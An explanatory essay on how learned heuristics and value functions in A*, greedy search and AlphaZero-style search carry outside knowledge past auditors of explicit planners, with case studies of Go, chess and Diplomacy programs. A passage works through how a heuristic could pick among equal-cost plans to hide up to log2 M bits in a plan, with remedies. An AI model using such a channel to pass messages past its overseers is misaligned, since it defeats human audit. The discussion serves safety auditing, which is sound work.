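# How learned heuristics and value functions carry outside knowledge into explicit search

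## What a search over a supplied model shows, and what its heuristic hides

Heuristic search is a problem-solving method in artificial intelligence in which a program looks ahead through possible sequences of actions and uses an estimate, the heuristic, to decide which to examine first. Route finders, logistics planners and many chess and Go programs work this way. The program needs a *supplied model*, which is a formal description of the possible states, the actions and their effects, and the goal. The search is *explicit* if the program finds its plan by generating successor states in that model and comparing them. Such a search can log its steps, and anyone with the same model can go through them one by one.

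The heuristic is harder to inspect than the supplied model. Programmers used to write heuristics by hand or derive them from the model. Now heuristic values often come from a neural network or language model trained on human games, sensor logs or large amounts of text, and it may have learned facts that the supplied model lacks. Every step of a plan can then be valid under the supplied model even if the planner chose that plan because of outside information.

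One reason to want a planner that reasons only within its supplied model is that people can read and dispute a formal model before the planner runs, which they cannot easily do with whatever a large network has absorbed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of safety proposals based on explicit models. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the model. These proposals cover how to check the system, but leave open how it was made and what knowledge it contains. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a reason to restrict the knowledge itself. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs a city's transit network. If the system has a model of what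 people approve of, a design that looks good to the reviewers is weaker evidence of a good design, because the system may have fitted its output to their judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant want the audit to be independent of the thing audited, and it is more independent when the planner models only tracks, trains and passenger numbers.

### A lift with two passengers

A lift serves three floors. It is on floor 1, where Ana is waiting. Ben is waiting on floor 2, and both want to go to floor 3. The lift can move to any other floor, pick up a passenger waiting on its current floor, or let out a passenger at their destination. Each action costs 1. The goal is to deliver both passengers.

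That is a complete supplied model. It is a small instance of Miconic, a standard test domain and one of those used in *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026). Planners usually read such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for classical planning problems. A state is the set of statements that are true at one moment, such as "Ana is aboard". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which add some statements and delete others. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes such a model in its most general form, as a start state, a function that returns the successors of any state, and a test for the goal. Applying that function to one state is called an *expansion*.

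The model contains nothing about Ana's job, Ben's bad knee or a door that sticks on floor 2. These omissions may not matter much for a lift. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly outside the laboratory and artificial settings such as a simulated Go board. Most useful models will leave out something that somebody cares about.

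### How the search picks the next state

A* (pronounced "A star") dates from 1968 and is still the standard algorithm for finding cheapest plans. It keeps a list of open states, which it has generated but not yet expanded, and a list of closed states, which it has expanded. For each open state *s* it computes

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to *s*, and h(s) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from *s* to the goal. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A**, set out the loop. The program takes the open state with the lowest f and generates its successors. It puts new successors on the open list. If it has met a successor before and the new path there is cheaper, it stores the cheaper path, and it reopens the state if the state was closed. The search ends when the program takes a goal state from the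 open list. Stored links then lead back from the goal to the start, and these links give the plan.

A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the true remaining cost in the supplied model. With an admissible heuristic, A* returns a cheapest plan whenever a plan exists. To see why, suppose the program were about to return a plan of cost 7 although a plan of cost 6 exists. Some state on the cheaper plan would still be open with its correct g, and its f would be at most 6 because h does not overestimate the remaining cost. So the program would have taken that state first.

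For the lift, Pereira and colleagues give an admissible heuristic that a language model wrote. Count 2 for every waiting passenger, who must still board and leave, and 1 for every passenger aboard, who must still leave. Then add 1 for each floor, other than the current one, where the lift still has to pick someone up or let someone out. Here is what the formula gives for some of the states in the example:

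| State | g | h | f | True remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ana aboard, lift on floor 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Ana aboard, lift on floor 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana aboard, lift on floor 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Ana delivered, lift on floor 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana delivered, lift on floor 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

A* starts by having Ana board, because moving the empty lift would give f = 7. The lift can then stop for Ben on floor 2 or take Ana straight to floor 3, and both states have f = 6. The direct trip is worse, since the lift must come back for Ben, but the heuristic underestimates how many actions the return takes. If A* tries the direct trip first, it delivers Ana, but f rises to 7 on the way back down, so A* returns to the open state on floor 2. It ends with the six-action plan: Ana boards, the lift moves to floor 2, Ben boards, the lift moves to floor 3,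 and both get out.

Greedy best-first search ignores g and always expands the open state with the lowest h. It often finds a plan faster but doesn't guarantee a short one. In the lift example, it reaches the same tie, since both states have h = 4. If it takes the direct trip, h falls to 3 once Ana gets out and stays at 3 when the lift goes back to floor 2. The state with Ana aboard on floor 2 still has h = 4, so the search never returns to it and produces a plan of seven actions.

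Games need another approach, because an opponent moves too and the tree is usually far too large to search to the end. AlphaZero, with which DeepMind reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go in 2017, runs a fixed number of simulated lines from the current position. Its neural network supplies two things for each position. One is a *value function*, an estimate of the long-run outcome. The other is a *policy prior*, a probability for each move that tells the search which moves to try first and most. At each position along a simulated line, the program follows the move *a* with the highest

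Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations through move *a*, and P(a) is the move's prior. N is the total number of visits to all moves at this position, N(a) is the number of visits to *a*, and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the program expands it, uses the network to estimate its value, and averages that value into Q for every move on the way. In match play, the program makes the move with the most visits after the last simulation.

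The second term is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits accumulate. The search therefore eventually tries even an unlikely move, though how long that takes depends on the move's prior.

### What an auditor can replay

Suppose an auditor has the lift model and the *search record*, the log of which states the program expanded, in what order and with what scores. She can recompute the successors of each expanded state and confirm that the search generated all of them and no others. She can also recompute g, confirm that the program always expanded the state with the lowest f next, and replay the finished plan from the start to the goal. None of these checks requires the heuristic to be accurate. A bad heuristic makes the search take longer or return a worse plan, but she can still detect any illegal action.

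People who want to use powerful AI for search rely on this division of labour. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann would leave the hard work of finding certificates to AI, while "the checker stays small and trusted". A certificate is a mathematical object that establishes a property of a system and is far easier to check than to find. Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, likewise proposes using superintelligent heuristics to speed up the search for proofs, provided that the program that checks the proofs is itself formally verified.

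The replay checks only against the model, and the model may be wrong about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that bound is about 90%.

A claim that no plan exists is also harder to check than a plan. A* discards any state to which the heuristic assigns an infinite value, because an admissible heuristic assigns one only to dead ends. If a learned heuristic mistakenly assigns an infinite value to a state that isn't a dead end, the search can miss every solution. The search record includes the discarded state, but the auditor has to search from that state to find out whether it led to a plan.

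She faces a similar difficulty with admissibility. If a state had h = 6 and the finished plan reached the goal from there in four actions, the record shows that the heuristic overestimated and so is not admissible. But finding no such case does not prove admissibility, because the heuristic must not overestimate at any state, and a search reaches few of them. The Rubik's Cube, for example, has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states. Pereira and colleagues point out that neither testing on example tasks nor learning from solved ones can establish admissibility, so they have a proof checker verify each heuristic for a whole family of tasks.

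The record omits the reason for each score. Suppose a trained network replaces the lift formula and gives h = 3 instead of 4 to the state in which Ana is aboard on floor 3. The network may have learned from the building's logs that Ana is a surgeon on call, or it may be slightly inaccurate at that point. The record would be the same in both cases. The auditor would learn even less from a log of a greedy search without the scores. Futuhi and Sturtevant note that greedy search depends only on how the heuristic ranks the states, so any two heuristics with the same ranking lead to the same search. A* also depends on the differences between scores, but adding the same amount to every score does not change the search.

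Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the reason behind a plan need not matter if the plan passes every check. Once the verifier has shown that the output satisfies the specification, the guarantee holds even if the system that produced it remains uninterpretable. That is right for whatever the specification covers. But if Russell is right that specifications for real tasks are almost never complete, many plans will pass, some of them better than others in ways the specification omits, and the heuristic helps decide which one the search returns.

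All of this assumes that the supplied model generates the successors. In the Tree of Thoughts method, which Sharon analyses, a language model proposes the next steps as text, and in many versions it also judges how promising they are. Expanding the same state twice can give different successors, so an auditor has no fixed list of legal steps to check the log against unless the designers add an external validator that rejects illegal ones. Outside facts can enter such a search through the steps themselves, not only through the scores as in the searches described above.

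### Outside data and outside knowledge

*Outside data* are training data that did not come from running the supplied model. *Outside knowledge* means any facts relevant to the task that are neither stated in the supplied model nor implied by it. The two often occur together, but an audit that treats them as the same will reach wrong conclusions.

Self-play is the clearest case of a value function learned without outside knowledge. A program plays against itself under the rules of the game, and the network learns to predict the results. Every position in the training data comes from the rules. The trained value function may go far beyond what any human player understands, but it only estimates what the rules imply. Given unlimited computing time, someone could work out the exact value of every position from the rulebook alone.

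A pattern database, an older example from classical planning, simplifies a problem, solves the simplified version completely and stores the distances. For the Rubik's Cube, it can ignore everything but the eight corner pieces, which leaves 8! × 3⁷, or about 88 million, arrangements. The exact distance for each is an admissible estimate for the full cube. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained neural networks to reproduce tables of this kind. Their training method penalises overestimates, but the networks still overestimated the stored distance in roughly one case in a million, except on the corner table, where the network learned every value exactly. A network can therefore be wrong about the model without any outside influence, so an odd score is weak evidence that a heuristic carries outside knowledge.

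A network can also learn things from outside data that the rules already imply. Records of human chess endings show that a king and rook normally beat a lone king, but this follows from the rules, and a network would also learn it through self-play. The same records show which openings people like to play, which cannot be calculated from the rules. An auditor can usually establish whether the developer used human games more easily than what the network learned from them. Their use alone does not show whether the network learned anything beyond what the rules imply.

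In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) made a similar distinction when he proposed "knowledge metering", the practice of controlling and auditing the information that a learning system receives. A capable learner could work out much of mathematics and logic unaided, but not a vocabulary, because logic does not determine whether the dictionary should be Chinese or Klingon. Facts that depend on history, or on physical constants such as the mass of the electron, must also come from outside the learner. If developers leave these facts out and monitor the inputs, the system should not acquire them.

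Drexler also saw that inference is the weak point, because the auditor has to count what the system can deduce from its inputs as well as the inputs themselves. He thought the extent of these deductions might be extraordinarily hard to judge when the inputs are samples of informal knowledge about the world. The tasks themselves carry information, so he suggested restarting the solver from a saved state after each one to keep that information from accumulating. Kumar and Garrabrant make the related point that puzzles reveal something about the people who set them. A supplied model allows similar inferences. If the PDDL file calls floor 3 "operating-theatre", A* itself makes no use of the name, but a language model that supplies the heuristic may infer from it that Ana is in a hurry.

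Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. They put systems with no world model at the bottom, since the assumptions these systems make about the world are implicit in their training data and implementation. A heuristic with outside knowledge brings some implicit assumptions back into a planner whose model is otherwise explicit. This can be useful, for instance when the supplied model is wrong about a real machine and a value function learned from the machine itself makes up for some of the error.

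### When the heuristic can change the result

With A* and an admissible heuristic, outside knowledge cannot change the cost of the plan. Suppose again that the network gives h = 3 to the state with Ana aboard on floor 3, because of her job. The true remaining cost is 5, so the heuristic is still admissible. A* now explores the direct trip first, but that trip leads to a seven-action plan. A* therefore returns the six-action plan in which the lift stops for Ben, and Ana gains nothing from being a surgeon.

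The heuristic can determine which of several equal-cost plans A* returns. When the lift arrives on floor 3 with both passengers, either can get out first at the same total cost, and the state after either exit has h = 1. If the network lowers h from 1 to 0 for the state after Ana's exit, that state has f = 5 instead of 6, so A* expands it first and returns the plan in which Ana leaves first. The heuristic remains admissible. The same method works for any lowest-cost plan in any model where every action costs 1. If h equals the true remaining cost everywhere except at the states on the preferred plan before the goal, where it is one lower, A* follows that plan to the goal.

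Choosing one of M plans can convey up to log₂ M bits of information. In a taller building, suppose the lift stops on ten floors and two passengers get out at each. Even with the route fixed, the order in which they get out allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans of equal cost. The choice among them can convey 10 bits, enough to spell out any two letters of the alphabet to someone who knows the code. If ten passengers get out on one floor instead, they can do so in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million, and the choice can convey almost 22 bits.

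These figures are upper limits, and the choice may be an accident of how the program breaks ties. The planner of Pereira and colleagues, for example, chooses the state with the lower h among those with equal f, and after that the state it added most recently. Still, the limit matters to anyone worried about hidden messages from a highly capable system. Dalrymple's 2023 list proposes limiting and penalising the complexity of the plans that people extract from such a system, so that a plan has too little room for an extra message. A simpler remedy for the lift is for the operator to sort the exits on each floor alphabetically after the search. This removes the freedom to choose their order, but it also discards any sensible basis the heuristic may have supplied for letting Ana out first.

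A heuristic that overestimates can lead the search to a higher-cost plan. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that, for A* with reopening, the extra cost is at most the largest overestimate at any state on an optimal plan. In the lift example, suppose the network gives h = 6 to the state with Ana aboard at floor 2, where the true remaining cost is 4. That state then has f = 8, so A* returns a seven-action plan before expanding that state. The extra cost is 1, within the bound of 2. The bound is useful only to someone who knows how far the heuristic can overestimate, which is often unknown for a large network.

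Greedy search offers no such protection, so the surgeon gets priority. If the direct trip to floor 3 has h = 3 and the stop for Ben has h = 4, the search goes straight to floor 3 and returns the seven-action plan. A one-point difference in one score, within the range that an admissible heuristic allows, determines the plan. The plan is legal and reaches the goal, but it is one action too long by the supplied model. An auditor who knows nothing about surgeons would attribute the extra action to greedy search, which does not guarantee a shortest plan.

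Search under a fixed budget behaves in much the same way, because the heuristic decides which part of the tree the program sees before time runs out. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions, by Russell's figure, so a Go program will always leave nearly everything unexamined. AlphaZero's rule makes the effect easy to calculate. Take two moves with the same value, so that Q is equal for both and stays equal, and give them priors of 0.9 and 0.1. The constant and the square root are then the same on both sides, and the program picks the move for which P(a) / (1 + N(a)) is larger. The favoured move starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.45 after one visit, 0.3 after two, and 0.1 after eight. Only then does it draw level with the other move, which has been waiting at 0.1. Of the first ten visits nine go to the favoured move and one to the other, and the pattern repeats. After 100 visits the count is 90 to 10. (Treating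 visits as divisible gives 90.8 and 9.2, or about 91 and 9.)

The program then plays the move with the higher prior. With the priors swapped, it would have played the other move, under the same rules and values and with an equally valid search record. If the priors came from human games, the choice between two moves that the search otherwise rated equally reflects human habit.

A difference in value can overcome the prior, given enough visits. With c = 1 and values between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win, the move with prior 0.1 must be better by about 0.16 to get half of 100 visits. With 10,000 visits, an advantage of about 0.016 is enough. The prior's influence is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits. More visits do less to reduce the influence of the value function, because Q is an average of the network's estimates except where a line reaches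 the end of the game and the rules determine the result. Further visits can keep adding any outside knowledge or mistakes in those estimates to the average.

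## Go and chess: the same rules with and without human games

Between 2015 and 2018, DeepMind built programs that play board games by using the rules to search through possible moves, with neural networks guiding the search. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned only by playing against themselves. The rules of Go hardly changed between versions, so comparing the programs shows fairly directly what human games add to a search.

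Human games cannot add anything about best play that the rules do not already imply. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, set out the reason. In Go and chess both players see the whole position and nothing depends on chance. Every position *s* therefore has an optimal value V(s), which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. At the end of a game the rules give the result. For any earlier position,

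V(s) = maxₐ [ −V(sₐ) ]

where sₐ is the position after the legal move *a*. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and one player's win is the other's loss. Working back from the final positions in this way would give every value without a single human game, but there are far too many lines of play. With about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, Go has around 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. Chess, with about 35 and 80, has more than 10¹²³.

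The rules of go and chess determine best play, but computing it from them is infeasible, so human games serve only as a shortcut. Those games also record people's habits, which are outside knowledge because the rules don't determine them.

### How human games entered AlphaGo

AlphaGo's first network learned to imitate people from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games between strong amateurs on KGS, an online Go server. After three weeks of training, it predicted the human move in 57% of positions it had not seen. A second, much simpler policy learned from 8 million positions on another server. It predicted the human move only 24% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the large network.

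DeepMind then made a copy of the imitation network and had it play against earlier versions of itself, strengthening the moves that led to wins. After a day the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. DeepMind then trained the value network on one position from each of over 30 million games that the copy played against itself. Silver and colleagues had first tried training the value network on the human games, but it memorised their results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. With the self-play data, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

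A developer could truthfully describe that value network as trained on self-play, but an auditor who relied on that description would miss the influence of human games. The player that generated the data started from the imitation network's weights. The imitation network also chose the opening moves of each training game, up to a random point, to make the positions more varied. The auditor therefore also has to ask which networks played the games.

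During a match, AlphaGo used nearly the same selection rule as AlphaZero, with priors from the imitation network. It evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game that the simple human-trained policy played to the end. Human data therefore influenced both which moves the search explored and how it scored positions.

The imitation network guided the search better than the self-play copy did, even though the self-play copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. The value function, however, gave better estimates when it was trained on the self-play copy's games. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. A later version beat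 Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero's list of what it was given

AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network of random weights and no games at all. For each move the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations. It stored the position, the share of visits π(a) that each move received, and, once the game was over, the winner *z*, written as 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce

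(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network's value *v* matches the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities *p* towards the visit shares, and the third keeps the weights small. A search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating the search, which makes the next search stronger. Three days of training produced 4.9 million games. All the training targets came from the rules and the program's own play.

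The developers also published a list of the domain knowledge that the program used, explicitly or implicitly. The list includes anything that someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game of the same general type.

| Item | Use in the program | Relation to the rules of Go |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, their effects and the final score | Generates and scores positions in the search | The supplied model itself |
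| A limit of 722 moves per game | Ends games that would otherwise go on too long | A practical addition |
| Tromp–Taylor scoring | Scores self-play games and simulations | One scoring system among several |
| A 19 × 19 grid as input | Matches the shape of the network to the board | Describes the board |
| Rotations and reflections | Turns each position into eight training examples | Implied by the rules |
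| Swapping the colours | Shows the board from the current player's side | Implied, apart from the points White gets for moving second |

The program trained under Tromp–Taylor rules because, unlike human scoring systems, they give a definite result even if play stops before the borders between territories are settled. Its matches used Chinese rules, so even in Go the model used in the search differed slightly from the game being played.

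The list omits some knowledge that earlier Go programs were given. Those programs all had a rule against filling in their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to learn that this is usually a mistake. Its input was 17 grids of ones and zeros: eight for the current player's stones over the last eight positions, eight for the opponent's, and one for the colour to move. AlphaGo's policy network had taken 48 grids, which included the number of empty points next to each group, the number of stones a move would capture, and whether a move would win a ladder, a forced chase that can run across the whole board.

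A program can compute all 48 of those grids from the rules and the game so far, so they contain no outside knowledge as defined here. But people chose them, and the choice affected how well AlphaGo played. With a network restricted to the stones and the recent moves, it won only 34% of its games against the version with all 48 grids. Ladders are among the first things a human beginner learns, and Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training.

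The inventory leaves out general engineering. The network's design came from image recognition, and the developers chose the search settings that worked best in self-play. Both reflect human experience with learning systems but contain no facts about how people play Go. The inputs are few enough to write down, so this is close to the knowledge metering that Drexler proposed. An auditor would still need the code and the training records to confirm that nothing else went in.

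### What the matches say about human data

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The absence of human games may not explain this score, because the two programs also differed in many other ways. In a separate comparison, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A lead of 1,200 points corresponds to winning about 999 games in 1,000, so the new design alone could have produced the 100–0 result.

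AlphaGo Master is a better opponent for this purpose because it had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero. It differed in three ways: its training started from human games, and it kept the older program's handcrafted features and quick playouts. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat it by 89 games to 11, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the human games from that of the other two differences.

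Silver and colleagues also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design purely to imitate the KGS games. The self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. This is a clean comparison between imitation and self-play, but it doesn't settle whether human games make a good starting point for self-play, because the imitating network never went on to play itself. Settling that would take a match between AlphaGo Zero and a copy that differs only in having started from human games, and DeepMind did not report one. The evidence shows that a Go program can become superhuman without human games, but it is still unclear how much human games help or hurt a program that uses them.

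Human games also carry knowledge about how people play, which the imitation experiment measures. On a set of professional games, the human-trained network gave its highest probability to the move played in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network of the same size and 51.3% for the larger one. So a program given only the rules and trained to win can predict about half of professional moves. The human-trained network's lead of about five points over the self-play network of the same size reflects outside knowledge about people, which did not make the human-trained program the stronger player.

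The self-play network predicted the results of those professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207 for the human-trained network. These figures come from the manuscript's table, although one sentence in its text gives the opposite order. Who is winning depends mostly on the position, and a network can learn to judge that from self-play. But the comparison is a little unfair to the human-trained network, because its developers gave game results very little weight in training to stop it memorising them.

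A value function learned from human results would estimate the outcome of human play rather than V(s), the outcome of best play. Suppose Black can win a position only through a sequence of forty exact moves that people rarely find. V(s) is a win for Black, but Black would have lost most of the human games, and a network that fitted them well would predict a loss. That prediction is accurate for human play, so a program designed to set traps for human opponents could use it, but it is an error in a search for the best move.

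### Chess: two sets of tables and two kinds of network

AlphaZero applied the self-play method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million training games for chess, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. The chess network's input was 119 grids: 14 for each of the last eight positions, showing the pieces and any repetition, and seven for the colour to move, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The program also received two facts that are not in the rulebook and would not help anyone choose a move. The typical number of legal moves set the amount of random exploration, and the typical length of a game determined when to stop a long game and call it a draw. The paper does not specify whether "typical"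 refers to human games or the program's own.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, even though only AlphaGo Zero used the symmetries of the board. In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

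| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero (chess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human positions in training | 28.4 million for the large policy network, 8 million for the fast policy | None | None |
| Self-play games | Over 30 million for the value network | 4.9 million in 3 days; 29 million in 40 days | 44 million |
| Input grids | 48, plus one for the value network | 17 | 119 |
| Score for a new position | Average of value network and quick playout | Value network | Value network |

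Silver and colleagues found that, during training, AlphaZero also discovered and often played all twelve chess openings that appeared more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. Seeing a program play the Sicilian Defence therefore does not show that it studied human games. The overlap was smaller in shogi, where AlphaZero often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, departing from it on the first move.

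Older chess programs stored human knowledge in a form people could read. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an opening book of a few thousand positions with recommended moves. It also had a much larger table, computed automatically from 700,000 grandmaster games. For each of several million opening positions, the table scored the moves grandmasters had played. A move's score depended on how often and how recently they had played it, how strong the players were, how the games ended, and whether commentators had marked the move as good or bad. Deep Blue added the score to its search as a bonus or penalty, with a maximum bonus of half a pawn. When a move's bonus was unusually large, Deep Blue could play it without searching.

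In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the opening book and the next eight automatically from the larger table, so those seventeen moves have no search record. It then searched for its eighteenth move, a queen move with a bonus of 0.17 pawns, and its nineteenth, a pawn move with a bonus of 0.09. Kasparov's reply led to a position outside the table, and Deep Blue searched without it from then on.

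With the table and the search scores, an auditor could subtract 0.17 from the queen move's score and see whether the move still came first. If another move overtook it, she would know that the grandmasters' games had decided the choice, and she could look up which games. The table contains outside knowledge, because the rules of chess don't imply that a move was fashionable in 1995 or that Kasparov liked it. Deep Blue used these facts as hints about the quality of a move, which the rules do determine. The developers of AlphaGo couldn't subtract one game's influence from its policy network in this way, and would have to retrain the network without that game.

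Stockfish moved from evaluating positions with rules that people could read to evaluating them with a neural network. The version that AlphaZero beat scored a position by adding up handcrafted features, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight the developers had tuned by hand and by computer. In 2020 the developers added a small neural network. The first such networks learned to reproduce scores from Stockfish's own searches, which still used the handcrafted features. Later ones learned largely from positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

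The training file in both cases is a long list of positions and scores, and it need not contain any human games. To find out where the scores come from, an auditor has to examine the engine that produced them. The scores for the early networks derive from features that people wrote down from their experience of chess, while those for the later ones derive from Leela's self-play, and so from the rules. Without a record of which engine supplied the scores, the auditor might not be able to tell which of these sources they came from.

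### Looking for human concepts inside the network

If the records are missing, an auditor might examine the network itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) did this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, using a technique called probing. They started with concepts that chess players use and that a program can compute for any position, many of them taken from the evaluation functions of existing chess engines. These included the presence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to promotion), mobility, king safety and a full evaluation of the position.

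For each concept they ran a large set of positions through AlphaZero and recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to its answer. They then fitted a simple formula, the probe, to predict the concept's value *y* from the activations *h* of a single layer:

y ≈ w · h + b

A penalty on the weights *w* kept most of them at zero, so the probe had to rely on a few activations. A probe can succeed just because the concept is easy to calculate from the board, so McGrath and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the network's raw input. If the probe on a layer predicted the concept better than the probe on the input, the network had computed part of the concept. They repeated this for every layer and for many copies of the network saved during training, to chart what AlphaZero had learned, when, and where in the network.

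Many human concepts could be reconstructed better from the layers of AlphaZero's network than from its input, although usually not completely. Many of them emerged at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing fast. A second training run followed much the same course. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value function from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the count of pieces explained most of it, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

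This is good evidence that the network contains the information, but weaker evidence that AlphaZero uses it, because probes measure correlation and a layer can contain information that has no effect on the chosen move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Finding a concept that people use in a network may be only weak evidence that the network was trained on human games. AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet it learned something close to king safety. King safety helps to win chess games because of the rules of chess, so both people and programs can learn it from play. Suppose a concept turns up in 95% of strong networks trained on human games and in 90% of those trained by self-play. Finding it in a network of unknown history then raises the odds that the developers used human games by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

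Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that are absent from human games. They searched the network's activations, without a list of known concepts, for directions that could account for a plan, for example by separating the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred from a worse one. Among these directions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights to keep the concept simple.

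Schut and colleagues then filtered the concepts in two ways. First, they kept a concept only if another network with no knowledge of it could learn it from example positions and make better choices as a result. Second, they tested for novelty by running both AlphaZero's games and human games through AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from the human games. The board positions in the human games were more varied, so a lack of variety does not explain why the information was missing.

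They then asked four of the world's top grandmasters to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. The players first tried on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time. In one position, most players would capture a kingside pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero brings its queen back so that it can move its pieces to the other wing. Four people are a small sample, and some of the improvement may come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The novelty filter compares games, so it may also let through ideas that players already understand but seldom get the chance to use.

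Even if the concepts are as new as they seem, they come from the rules and contain no outside knowledge. A new idea also wouldn't prove that a program had learned without human games. The standard example of a machine's original idea in Go, which Schut and colleagues also cite, is move 37 in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, but AlphaGo had learned its priors from people.

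An auditor who wants to know whether a Go network has learned from human games would do better to test choices that the rules don't determine. She could compare how often it and a self-play network of similar size and strength predict professional moves. DeepMind's human-trained and self-play networks differed by 5.3 percentage points on this measure. On 10,000 positions, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 1.5 points. The match in size and strength matters because a larger self-play network closed almost half the gap without training on human games. The test would also miss a program that started with human games and then trained on self-play for so long that it lost the habits it had learned from the human games.

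## Diplomacy: conventions that the rules do not contain

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command the armies and fleets of one European power in the early twentieth century. The best move depends partly on what the other six players usually do, so a program needs facts from human games that it could not work out from the rules. In Go and chess, the rules determine the best move, and human games can only help a program find it sooner.

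The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each power starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and a player who gets 18 centres wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. Researchers mostly use no-press Diplomacy, a variant in which players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

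If the game ends in a draw, a player with C centres scores C² divided by the sum of all seven players' squared centre counts. A player with 10 centres against three players with 8 each scores 100/292, or 34%. The seven scores add up to 100%, so equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

### Two ways to attack Munich

Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and Italy has one in Tyrol. Both provinces border Munich, where Germany has a single army. An attack needs support to succeed, so one of the two has to attack and the other has to support.

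| | Italy attacks | Italy supports France |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks | Fails | Succeeds |
| France supports Italy | Succeeds | Fails |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If France and Italy each value Germany's loss of the province the same whichever of them takes it, "France attacks, Italy supports" is one equilibrium and "Italy attacks, France supports" is another. If France has learned the first and Italy the second, both attack and fail every time, even though each plays its part of an equilibrium.

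A full game contains many choices like this. Ten of them, with two options each, allow 1,024 different conventions. Two players who chose at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of agreeing on all ten.

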